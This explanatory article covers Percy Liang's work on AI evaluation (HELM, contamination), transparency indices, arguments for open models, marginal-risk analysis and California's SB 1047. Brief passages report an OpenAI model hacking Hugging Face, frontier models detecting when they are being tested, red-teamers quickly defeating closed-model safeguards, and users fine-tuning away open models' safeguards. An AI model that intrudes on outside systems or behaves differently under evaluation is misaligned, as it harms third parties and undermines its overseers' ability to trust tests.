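# Percy Liang on AI risk, openness and open foundation models

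## Who is Percy Liang, and how does his Stanford center evaluate AI models?

Percy Liang is a computer scientist at Stanford University who studies language models. He directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which builds, tests and documents such models. He also co-founded Together AI, a company that sells computing for open models, and started Marin, a project that develops models in public. On AI risk, Liang holds that openness makes AI safer and that policy should follow the evidence. Both views build on his longer effort to let outsiders check AI research, much of it spent measuring what models can do and what their developers disclose.

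### Career and roles

Liang studied at MIT and completed a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2011. His early research was on semantic parsing, which translates ordinary sentences into formal expressions that a computer can execute. He later helped create SQuAD, a widely used set of reading-comprehension questions, and devised inputs that made apparently capable language systems fail.

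Reproducibility was an early concern for Liang. On his homepage, *Percy Liang*, he describes CodaLab Worksheets, a platform that runs researchers' experiments and keeps a full record of each one, from raw data to final result. His group posts its papers there in executable form so that readers who doubt a result can rerun the experiment.

CRFM followed in August 2021. In Potts's *Podcast episode* (2022), an interview with a Stanford colleague, Liang said the center began when he half-seriously asked another professor why they shouldn't train a GPT-3 at Stanford. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had surprised him with its range. It was trained only to predict the next piece of text, yet it could translate, summarize and answer questions. Colleagues soon persuaded him that copying the model would not be enough, and the plan widened to include law, economics, medicine and philosophy.

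The center's founders also coined the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. More than 175 researchers joined the initiative, according to *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021), the launch announcement from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The announcement also included a complaint that a few companies held the computing power and expertise needed to train these models, and often did not release the data and code that others would need to repeat the training. Liang returns to this complaint throughout his later work.

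Sources differ on Liang's current rank. The speaker biography for *Marin* (2026), his invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April, gives "Professor". Stanford Engineering's *Percy Liang* has "Professor" in its headline but "Associate Professor" in the text below, and Liang's homepage also has "Associate Professor". The ICLR biography is the most recent dated source, so "Professor" is probably correct and "Associate Professor" out of date. The biography also lists him as a co-founder of a second startup, Simile AI.

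### Degrees of openness

Developers use the word "open" to mean different things. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, withholds the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3, but the developer may still keep the training data and code private. Liang reserves the term open-source for a model released with its weights, its code and full information about its training data. One of his examples is OLMo, from the research institute AI2. In open development, the approach behind Marin's models, the team also publishes the whole research process as it happens, including failed experiments, and lets outsiders take part.

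In 2024, Liang told Air Street Press, a venture-capital firm's publication, why he considers it insufficient to release only a model's weights. Someone who trains a model further without the original data risks erasing abilities it already had, he said, and outsiders who do not know what went into the training cannot tell what a test score means. He said researchers accepted this low standard because they were used to accessing frontier models, the most capable in existence, through paid services and were grateful to get the weights at all.

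### HELM

CRFM's main contribution to testing is HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which it released in November 2022. Liang argued for it by pointing out that companies were starting to sell access to foundation models, and he told Potts that buyers needed "a nutrition label or a spec sheet" for them.

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues reviewed the published results for more than 40 models and found that some prominent ones had no test in common. For example, the original papers for Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model did not share a single dataset. Even when two developers had used the same test, they had often run it differently. Changing the wording and arrangement of the prompt could move one model's accuracy on one task from 30% to 80%.

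Before choosing any datasets, HELM's designers listed what they would ideally test. They call each use case, such as answering questions about news articles in English, a scenario, and define it by its task, type of text and language. They selected 16 core scenarios from this list and recorded what they had left out, including nearly everything outside English. Another 26 scenarios test particular skills and risks, such as reasoning, disinformation and the copying of copyrighted text, bringing the total to 42.

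They then measured more than accuracy. The core scenarios have seven kinds of metric:

- accuracy;
- calibration, meaning whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right;
- robustness to disturbances such as typing errors;
- fairness, for instance when the same question comes in another dialect;
- bias;
- toxicity;
- efficiency.

The team could measure 98 of the 112 possible combinations of 16 scenarios and seven metrics. Earlier benchmarks (standard sets of tests for comparing models) had tended to prioritize accuracy and to check for qualities such as toxicity on a separate dataset, if at all. Applying all the metrics to the same scenario shows the trade-offs between them. For example, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia ranked third for accuracy on a test of story comprehension, with 72.6%, but its score fell to 38.9% when the researchers altered the text with changes such as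 typing errors.

Finally, the team held the conditions constant by giving every model the same simple prompts, each with five worked examples before the question. Running 30 models from 12 organizations took about $38,000 in fees for commercial services and 19,500 hours of processor time for the open models. Before HELM, the average model had been tested on 17.9% of the core scenarios. HELM raised that to 96.0%, and technical faults in particular models accounted for the remaining gaps.

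Liang and colleagues acknowledge that HELM compares models under uniform, fair conditions but does not find the best that each can do, since a model that does poorly on a plain prompt may do well on one written to suit it. The comparison also gave an early measurement of the gap between open and closed models. In 2022 the best models with restricted access were more accurate than the open ones on every core scenario, though new open releases had narrowed the gap considerably within a year.

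HELM's designers intended it to be a "living benchmark", and it grew for some years. CRFM produced a shorter version, HELM Lite, with ten scenarios. *HELM Benchmark*, a wiki article on systems-analysis.ru, also lists versions for general capabilities, safety, medicine, images and audio. CRFM added an Arabic leaderboard in December 2025. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have kept the software running as best they can since June 1, 2026, and the old leaderboards remain online, but nobody will add new features or evaluations. Some tests may stop working as companies retire models or change the services HELM uses. HELM is therefore still useful as software and as a historical record, but its official leaderboards don't cover models released since the summer of 2026.

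### When the test is in the training data

A standardized test still misleads if the model was trained on the answers. Suppose 40 of a test's 100 questions appeared with their answers in the model's training data. The model recalls all 40 and gets half of the other 60 right. Its developer reports a score of 70%, but the model scores only 50% on the questions that weren't in its training data. Researchers call the shared material test-train overlap, or contamination.

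Training data can overlap with test questions without any dishonesty by the developer. Developers train on huge collections of web pages, and many test sets are on the web. Other tests draw their questions from public material such as Wikipedia, which is already in the training data. A company may also store the questions that outside testers send to its model and use them to train the next one. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), with Liang as the senior author, describes a case involving GPT-4. OpenAI reported strong results for the model on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and said that there was no contamination. Someone then found that GPT-4 solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems they tried but none of the more recent ones.

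Zhang and colleagues examined the flagship models of 30 developers that had published scores on public tests. They found enough information to interpret those scores for only nine models. Four developers had released their training data, so anyone could search it for test questions. The other five, including the developers of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, had published either an analysis of the overlap between training data and test questions or a method for filtering test questions out.

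The bar for passing was low, because the researchers checked whether a developer had disclosed something meaningful and did not judge whether its method was good. GPT-4 is therefore one of the nine models that passed, even though it is also the paper's main example of a misleading score. Nine is better read as an upper limit on how many of the 30 models had trustworthy results.

Other remedies have weaknesses. Testers can keep their questions secret, but then everyone has to trust one organization's judgment of the test. They can write new questions after each model's training ends, but this costs money and makes it hard to compare results from year to year. Outsiders can look for signs of memorization, but a developer could train its model to hide them. Zhang and colleagues want developers to publish a measure of overlap next to each score, much as statisticians publish a confidence interval,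 or to release the training data. Speaking for himself, Liang told Air Street Press more bluntly that "current model evaluation is fundamentally broken."

HELM is exposed to the same problem because its tests are public. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes "cheating" models that researchers deliberately trained on the test sets of all ten HELM Lite scenarios. Publishing the questions lets others reproduce a result, but it also lets anyone fake a high score. Developers therefore also have to be open about their training data, because otherwise this cheating is hard to detect.

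Even an uncontaminated test can measure the wrong thing. Language models score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams, but these exams contain tidy questions with one right answer, unlike most hospital work. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* cites a review in which only 5% of evaluations of medical AI had used real patient data. This gap led Stanford researchers, including Liang, to build MedHELM, the medical version of HELM, around tasks that clinicians perform.

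Measurements of safety and ethics are weaker still. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the institute's yearly survey of the field, notes in its chapter on responsible AI that developers of frontier models rarely report results on benchmarks in this area. The standardized data needed to track progress in fairness, privacy and explainability over time do not exist. The chapter also cites research in which improving safety reduced accuracy and improving privacy reduced fairness. HELM's designers built it to show such trade-offs, but it stopped taking new evaluations in 2026.

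### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Because so much depends on what developers choose to reveal, Liang and colleagues at Stanford, MIT and Princeton began to measure that too. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) assesses transparency with 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. They cover the resources behind a model, such as data, labor and computing power; the model itself, including its risks and how the developer tested for them; and what happens after release, including who uses the model, under what rules and with what effects. A developer earns one point for each indicator it satisfies with its flagship model. Developers can contest their scores before publication, and in 2023 eight out of ten did.

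| Edition | Developers scored | Average | Highest | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports by the developers |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 (IBM) | Reports by seven developers; the team's own research for six |

Transparency thus appeared to rise sharply and then fall back almost to where it began, but both changes are somewhat misleading. For the second edition, the team asked companies to submit reports. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), 14 developers did so. Many published information they had never released before, on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Much of the rise therefore happened because the team asked companies for information and scored them on it, which is a point in the index's favor.

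The fall in the average score is harder to interpret. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) rewrote the indicators, made several of them stricter, and added four companies, all with low scores: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without them, the 2025 average is about 49, so around half of the apparent 17-point drop comes from adding these companies.

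Stricter marking does not explain all of the remainder. IBM and Writer raised their scores under the new criteria, while Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18. Meta had released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30% in a year. The safest conclusion is that several large developers became more secretive between 2024 and 2025, but by less than the averages suggest.

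On test-train overlap, the 2025 edition found no company whose disclosure was adequate.

On the index, developers of open-weight models score higher on average than developers of closed ones, but two companies, IBM and AI21 Labs, account for that lead with an average of 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, average 30. In Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Liang and three co-authors warn against assuming that a company that releases its weights will be transparent about anything else.

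One objection is that these scores measure disclosure rather than safety, so a careful laboratory that publishes little can score well below a careless one with a diligent compliance department. For example, a developer earns a point for publishing its risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which it would act, whether they are cautious or reckless. Disclosing water use or the company's organization chart counts for as much as disclosing the measures that prevent theft of the model's weights. Effort also affects the scores, since Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

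The objection is valid if the index is read as a safety ranking, but its creators do not claim that it is one. They argue that outsiders cannot hold a company accountable for practices they don't know about. A few indicators reward conduct as well as disclosure. For example, a developer earns the point for risk evaluation only if it tested for risks before release. Still, nobody has shown that developers with higher scores have fewer accidents or less misuse. Lawmakers in California and the European Union have since made some disclosure compulsory, so whether transparency improves safety now matters for policy as well as research.

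### Together AI and the question of interest

Liang also has a commercial stake in openness through Together AI, founded in 2022, which runs a cloud platform where customers train, adapt and operate open models. The company also produced RedPajama, an open dataset for training language models, and models built on it. The acknowledgments in *RedPajama* (2024) show that the work had public support, in the form of computing time on Summit, a supercomputer at a US national laboratory.

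Together AI gains when open models spread. A customer who chooses a closed model generally has to buy access from its developer or that developer's partners, but the user of an open model can take it to any company with suitable machines, including this one. Rules that restricted the release of weights would shrink its market. Liang's research sometimes covers the company's own models. One of the four models that Zhang and colleagues credited with open training data was Together AI's RedPajama-INCITE. Favoritism is an unlikely explanation, since the data were either public or not, but readers of Liang's work on openness should know of the connection.

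In 2022, Potts had asked Liang about independence, noting that Stanford researchers take funding from technology companies and send their students to work there. Liang called it "a really good and tough question." He replied that the center and the industry were separate, and that CRFM would point out problems in a company's models, give the company a chance to fix them, and challenge it if it did not. Earlier in the interview, he had said that CRFM did research for the public good and had no interest in commercializing the models it trained. Both statements were about the center, not his own business interests.

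Liang advocated reproducibility before the company existed. CodaLab dates from the 2010s, and CRFM was already objecting to unreleased data and code in 2021. This is evidence against the suspicion that he took up openness for money. It is weaker evidence about his motives for supporting open weights, which is where he and his critics disagree. CodaLab let researchers share experiments so that others could check them, and a person can fully support this kind of sharing while doubting that anyone should be free to download the weights of a very capable model. Liang has a financial interest in open weights as well as a belief in them.

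## Why does Liang think openness makes AI safer?

In his late-2024 interview with Air Street Press, Liang denied any trade-off between openness and safety and called openness "essential for safety." Many critics of open releases instead weigh the benefits of openness against the danger. Liang argued that open models make safety research possible, that outsiders can audit them, that they keep power from concentrating, and that the safeguards on closed models fail too. Some of these arguments depend on open weights, others on open data, and the last on neither.

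### Testing the argument

Liang gives the example of safety research that became possible when Meta gave researchers the weights of Llama. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024), which Liang wrote with 24 others, makes a fuller case. It argues that researchers need weights for several kinds of work on how models function internally and how to secure them. Researchers also need a copy that stays the same, because companies regularly retire old models, and experiments on those models can't then be repeated. A closed model's filters can also block a study. One project simulated human behavior, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed.

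This argument does require access to the model's weights, and sometimes to its training data, since nobody can tell whether a model amplifies biases in that data without seeing it. But the weights don't have to be public. A developer could share them only with vetted researchers, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) explores alternatives of this kind. The drawback is that the developer may then choose who studies its product.

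On auditing, Liang pointed to Linux and other open-source programs that run much of the internet, which he considers more secure and more widely trusted because they are open. But nobody can read billions of weights and spot a mistake, as programmers can with source code. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) that the benefit of having many people inspect the code mostly doesn't carry over to open-weight models. Liang's Stanford colleague James Landay, the director of Stanford HAI, is nearly as critical. In the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), he calls releasing only the weights "open distribution", because users still can't see how the developer built the model or why it behaves as it does.

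Liang would probably agree, given how strictly he defines open-source. The comparison with Linux therefore supports publishing data and code. Even then it is imperfect, because Linux users who install a fix are protected from the old flaw, but an attacker can keep using an older, less guarded model.

The argument about power does depend on weights, because organizations need them to customize a model and run it wherever they like. In a May 2024 podcast interview, Imbue's *Percy Liang, Stanford*, Liang complained that a few people behind closed doors decide what values a model has. He said it was "not a viable way forward" for a single organization to promise to take care of this. But Kapoor and colleagues say open models are unlikely to make the markets for chips and computing less concentrated. Spreading power also provides a different kind of safety, since it protects people from domination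 by a few companies but not from criminals. Liang also told Imbue that society becomes polarized if everyone has their own customized model, and open weights make such customization easier.

Liang's last argument is about the weaknesses of closed models. He told Air Street Press that red-teamers, testers who play the part of an attacker, routinely get past closed models' safeguards within hours. He took this as a sign that people understand the models poorly and should study them in the open before building critical infrastructure on them. This is a good reason not to assume that closed models are safe, but it doesn't show that open ones are equally safe. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block an account and repair a weakness. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that imperfect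 safeguards still help, just as a pistol is safer in a locked cabinet than on a table. Artzi adds that someone has to answer for a closed model. When an OpenAI model hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face could turn to OpenAI. The incident also supports Liang's argument, since the model was closed.

### Liang on catastrophic risk

Liang has said less about the possibility that AI causes a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control. In *Community Perspective*, an undated interview probably from 2023, Schmidt Sciences asked him whether language models understand anything. He said he was no philosopher, and that if models had understanding, it was "an alien form". He thought focusing too much on the question could distract from more pressing problems, because a model can do great damage without understanding anything, for example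 by producing effective disinformation. He wanted people to treat these systems as tools, measure their capabilities and risks rigorously, and develop them without taking on too much risk.

At the end of his interview with Air Street Press, Liang said that anyone who believes the most catastrophic predictions "just shouldn't build models at all." He did not say there whether he thought the predictions were false. He was arguing that a company that expects disaster can't justify building the technology by keeping the weights to itself. That is a fair challenge to developers who warn of extinction while racing to build stronger systems. It is less persuasive against people with intermediate views, who might consider today's models acceptable and expect danger from later ones, or believe that a developer who can still switch a model off is in a better position than one who can't.

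These appear to be his most direct public statements on the subject. His April 2026 talk at ICLR was about Marin, and the 2025 article he co-wrote for Stanford's AI institute was about transparency. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, lists him under both its AI Safety Science and AI2050 programs, so he does some kind of safety work.

Public statements reveal little more about Liang's views. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, from the same year, calls openness "an antidote, not a poison." Liang is not among the lead signatories of either, but he may still have signed, since Mozilla's statement alone has 1,821 signatures, and even if he didn't, people decline to sign for many reasons. Among his co-authors on the 2024 paper, Dawn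 Song of Berkeley signed the statement about extinction, and at least nine others signed Mozilla's. Song's example suggests that someone can take extinction seriously and still co-write a paper that calls the evidence against open models weak.

In July 2026, companies and other organizations published Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which warns against premature restrictions on open models. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, signed it, but a company's signature is poor evidence of a co-founder's personal opinion. Liang's absence isn't evidence of his opinion either, because only organizations signed.

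### The marginal-risk framework

Liang's views on misuse rest on marginal risk, the risk an open model adds beyond what closed models or existing technology already make possible. If a scammer can get the same help from a web search, an open model that provides it adds little risk. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief Liang co-wrote, called marginal risk the critical question. Two months later, Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure, and Liang and four co-authors signed a blog post presenting it.

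"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" defines an open foundation model as one with widely available weights, a looser standard than Liang's definition of open-source. Such models differ from closed ones in five ways. More people can get them, and users can customize them more freely and run them on their own machines. Developers can't take them back and can't easily monitor what people do with them. The same property often brings both a benefit and a risk. For example, running a model locally helps hospitals keep patient records private, but it also helps criminals hide their plans.

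An analyst assesses a particular kind of misuse in six steps. One example in the paper is about automated tools that search software for vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could exploit.

1. Identify the threat. Attackers could use a model to find vulnerabilities automatically. They range from lone hackers to governments, with very different resources.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws, and some used closed models. They also have a natural advantage, because they need one working flaw while defenders have to guard against all of them.
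3. Establish the existing defenses. Organizations layer their protections so that one failure doesn't expose everything. They scan their own software first, and many pay outsiders to report flaws.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating this work with open models. A closed model would be easier to monitor, but its developer would struggle to tell an attacker from a security engineer, since both ask it to find flaws.
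5. Ask how easily society can defend against the new risk. Defenders can use the same models. Researchers had already used them to improve a popular tool for testing software, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and will invest in using them. It also assumes that improving models won't dramatically shift the balance toward attackers.

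Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time. But using the same six steps, they found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had used open image models to make large numbers of these images. Users could adapt the models to a particular victim and easily get around any safeguards, and some of the models could run on a phone. Kapoor and colleagues found few promising defenses, though they thought authorities could act against people who distribute the images or models tailored to make them.

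They also applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse: targeted email scams, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, scams with cloned voices, sexual images made without consent, and child sexual abuse material. Six of the seven were incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study may still be right, but cannot show by itself that open models add risk. The gaps also help explain why researchers talked past each other. One study could show that a language model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and a critic could reply, also correctly, that the information was already online.

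This finding was about the state of the research. Too few studies had made the comparison to show whether the added risk was small or had just not been measured. Liang was careful about this when he spoke to Air Street Press. He said there was "little compelling evidence" of added risk for most kinds of misuse, and that people should keep watching because this could change.

The framework has other limits, most of which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It does not weigh benefits against risks, so it isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It covers only harms that someone has already thought of. It also leaves out scenarios in which AI systems take over, which Kapoor and colleagues call speculative, so it doesn't address worries about losing control of AI.

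### Objections to releasing weights

The most basic objection is that a release is permanent. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability a month later can do nothing about the copies already in circulation. Supporters of open models concede this. Kapoor and colleagues call release irreversible, and Microsoft's letter says that developers can't control weights once they are released. The letter argues that attackers will have advanced AI in any case and defenders need models of comparable ability. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, recommends releasing models in stages and helping defenders prepare. Releasing in stages makes a mistake less likely but can't undo one. Companies that host open models for customers could also do some monitoring, and Kapoor and colleagues name Together AI as one such host. Hosts couldn't monitor someone who runs a model on their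 own computer.

A related objection is that users can remove an open model's safeguards by training it further. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that most of the defenses proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, assume that bad actors can't get the weights, so they fail for open models. One response is to build safety into the model itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names tamper resistance as a key goal, and one of its methods is to choose the training data more carefully, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge to unlock. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), nobody yet knows how well this will work. Liang's reply that closed safeguards also fail partly answers the objection, but a developer can repair a closed model.

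Small additions to risk can also accumulate. Suppose each new open model makes some kind of attack 5% more likely than the best existing model does. Each release looks harmless compared with the one before, but after ten releases the attack is 63% more likely. OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model from 2025, shows how this could happen. OpenAI released it after deciding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls this standard "a moving target" and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks, without publishing comparable tests.

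The 2024 framework is less vulnerable to this problem than the way companies have used the idea. Its second step is to assess the risk in a world without open models, so earlier open releases would not raise the baseline, though progress in closed models still would. An analyst who always compares the newest open model with the newest closed one could therefore approve every release while the total risk rose.

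The deepest disagreement is about what to do before there is evidence of the risks. Seger and colleagues accept that open-source software has brought large benefits, but argue that some highly capable models expected in the near future could pose risks extreme enough to outweigh these, and that developers should not open such models, at least at first. Wrongly withholding a model is easier to correct than wrongly releasing it, because a developer can release a model later but can't withdraw it once it is open. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues against holding open models back as a precaution, while granting that a frontier model's risks may be new and unfamiliar. Delay does have drawbacks, including that some safety research can't be done in the meantime. But when a plausible harm is very large and irreversible, it seems unreasonable to take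 precautions only after someone has demonstrated it.

### Does the 2024 judgment still hold?

Open models have come much closer to the frontier since Liang said that evidence of added risk was thin. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured the gap in cybersecurity ability. On that estimate, defenders have about half a year between when a closed model gains a new ability to attack and when anyone can download an unmonitored model with the same ability. The open model makes a real difference to a criminal whom a closed service would have blocked, even though open models seem to add little risk when compared only with the best closed ones.

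Attackers are now using such models. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, CyberScoop (November 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had warned of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to AI services. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them.

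This partly overturns the 2024 analysis of cybersecurity. The fourth step of that analysis, which covered only the search for vulnerabilities, found no known cases of successful malicious use. The same is not true today of cyberattacks in general, and making familiar attacks cheaper and faster adds risk. The fifth step has held up better, since ordinary defenses still work when organizations use them. The British warning doesn't separate the effect of open models from that of resold access, so the size of the marginal risk remains unknown. Liang's statement that there is little compelling evidence was reasonable for cyberattacks in 2024 but is now out of date.

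The evidence on biological weapons comes from tests and is harder to interpret. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the relevant information, and added that information may not be the main obstacle to such an attack. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers estimated how dangerous gpt-oss could become if someone deliberately trained it for harm, and compared it with existing models. They tested the rival open models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, without such training, which made the comparison strict toward gpt-oss. They still found no substantial increase in danger.

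That result supports Liang's judgment for one model in 2025, but it does not extend to the far stronger open models of late 2026. Stanford HAI describes Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 as approaching the best American models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that testing has also become less reliable, because frontier models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Most evaluations still don't compare a model systematically with what was already available, it adds, the same gap that Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones, and warns that some could enable serious misuse even if their developers build in safeguards.

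## What regulation has Liang supported, and where did he stand on SB 1047?

Liang has backed rules requiring developers to test their models and disclose more about them, but he has been wary of rules on what they may release. California's SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, contained both kinds. Liang appears never to have taken a public position on the bill. The evidence for his views comes from voluntary norms he proposed in 2022, when there was little AI law, and from later papers with many co-authors.

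### Voluntary limits on release

In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (May 2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues objected to each developer deciding alone how to release its models. They argued that a single careless release of a powerful model could hurt many people, and that even if every existing model was acceptable to release, later ones might not be. By "release" they meant giving outside researchers access to a model, its code or its data.

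They wanted developers to widen access in stages, first to colleagues the developer trusts, then to researchers who apply, and then to the general public. They wanted the public to get access only after there had been some time for analysis and the model had met a safety standard.

A review board would handle the middle stage. A researcher would submit a two- or three-page proposal explaining the purpose of the work, the access it needed and how the researcher would manage the risks. At least three reviewers, including the developer, would assess it, and the board would make a recommendation. The developer could overrule the board, but the wider community would know. No such board appears to have formed. It also could not have restrained a reckless developer, who could decline to take part.

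This proposal is more cautious than Liang's later statements. In 2022 he and his co-authors described a tension between open science and the unsafe uses that release makes possible, but in 2024 he denied any trade-off between openness and safety. The two positions are partly compatible, since researchers with controlled access can still check a company's claims. But if models have to meet a safety standard before public release, some will stay closed.

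A month later, on June 21, Liang and the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich circulated a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan, according to The Gradient (2022). Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, had trained this language model on more than three million threads from a 4chan board known for racist and violent speech. He then used it to post over 30,000 messages there without revealing that a bot had written them. By July 5 the statement had 360 signatures, including that of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Liang and Reich objected to how Kilcher had used the model, but accepted that someone might have a good reason to train one on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it.

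In March 2023, Liang's own center had to withdraw part of its release of Alpaca, a small model that could follow instructions. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), a post with Liang among its eight authors, describes how the team spent less than $600 to further train Meta's LLaMA 7B on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. When the five student authors compared Alpaca's answers with the OpenAI model's without knowing which was which, Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89.

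The team published the data and the training recipe and asked Meta for guidance on releasing the weights. It also put a demo online with a content filter, a hidden watermark in the output and a ban on commercial use. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the recipe would show bad actors what was possible. They reasoned that once the recipe was public, the data, code and weights would add little further risk. This is an early form of the marginal-risk argument, and it has the same problem of a shifting baseline.

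The team took the demo down on March 21, eight days after the announcement. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the team cited hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters." The code stayed online, and the team could not have withdrawn the recipe or data as it did the demo.

### The burden on open developers

By late 2023, governments were drafting binding rules, and Liang and his co-authors turned to the side effects. In their December 2023 policy brief, Bommasani and colleagues argued that a rule can apply equally to every developer and still do the most damage to open ones. They gave several examples:

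- **Liability for what users do.** An open developer can't police its users, so a law that holds developers responsible for users' output exposes it to far more lawsuits.
- **Watermarks.** Existing watermarks for text do not survive when a user modifies the model, so an open developer may be unable to comply with a rule that requires them.
- **Training data.** A developer that publishes its data is easier to sue for copyright infringement than one that hides the same data. The brief's authors suggested that compulsory disclosure might sometimes help, because it would remove the advantage of secrecy.

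They also thought that licensing the largest models would miss the best-documented harm from open models (fake sexual images and child abuse material), because image models need far less computing power. They preferred measures closer to the point of harm, such as social media platforms limiting the spread of disinformation and companies that sell genetic material screening their customers. Bommasani and colleagues published a version of the argument in the journal *Science* in October 2024.

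The brief is convincing that liability falls harder on open developers, because they have given up control over how people use their models, but this doesn't show that the burden would be unfair. Liability gives developers a reason not to release dangerous models, which may be what lawmakers want, but it punishes developers of harmless models for nothing. Whether the burden is fair therefore depends on the size of the risk, and according to the brief there was little evidence about that.

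Liang also had an interest in Together AI that the brief left out. The brief names the company among the developers that publish training data and so face greater legal risk, but its biography of Liang lists only his Stanford positions.

### What SB 1047 required

The California legislature passed SB 1047, sponsored by State Senator Scott Wiener, in late August 2024. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (FLOPs) and cost more than $100 million. Meta had used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train its largest open model at the time, well under half the threshold, so the bill concerned future open models. It allowed a state agency to change the computing threshold from 2027.

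A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) became the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs and spent more than $10 million. Below that level, lawmakers seem to have wanted the original developer to remain responsible, but the bill was poorly drafted. Read literally, its definition of a modified copy excluded any fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million, which is nearly all fine-tuning.

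SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm," which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if a person who did the same would be committing a serious crime. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. That exclusion is close to Liang's marginal-risk test, so the bill conflicted with his thinking less than its opponents' rhetoric might suggest.

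Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan, publish a redacted version of that plan and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause critical harm. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harm.

The shutdown duty drew particular criticism. Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford HAI, said it would discourage people from building on open models that someone might later disable (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). But in the bill as passed, the duty covered only models and copies that the developer controlled, so developers did not have to be able to disable weights on someone else's computer.

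Open developers had more reason to worry about the duty of care, because it required developers to consider what people might do with a model after modifying it, including removing its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model therefore had to judge whether it would still be acceptably safe without those safeguards.

### Liang and the bill

Li and Liang work at the same institute, but Li spoke only for herself in opposing the bill. Liang is not among the 228 signatories of an *Open Letter* that asked Newsom to veto it. One Together AI employee signed, but that is not evidence of Liang's opinion.

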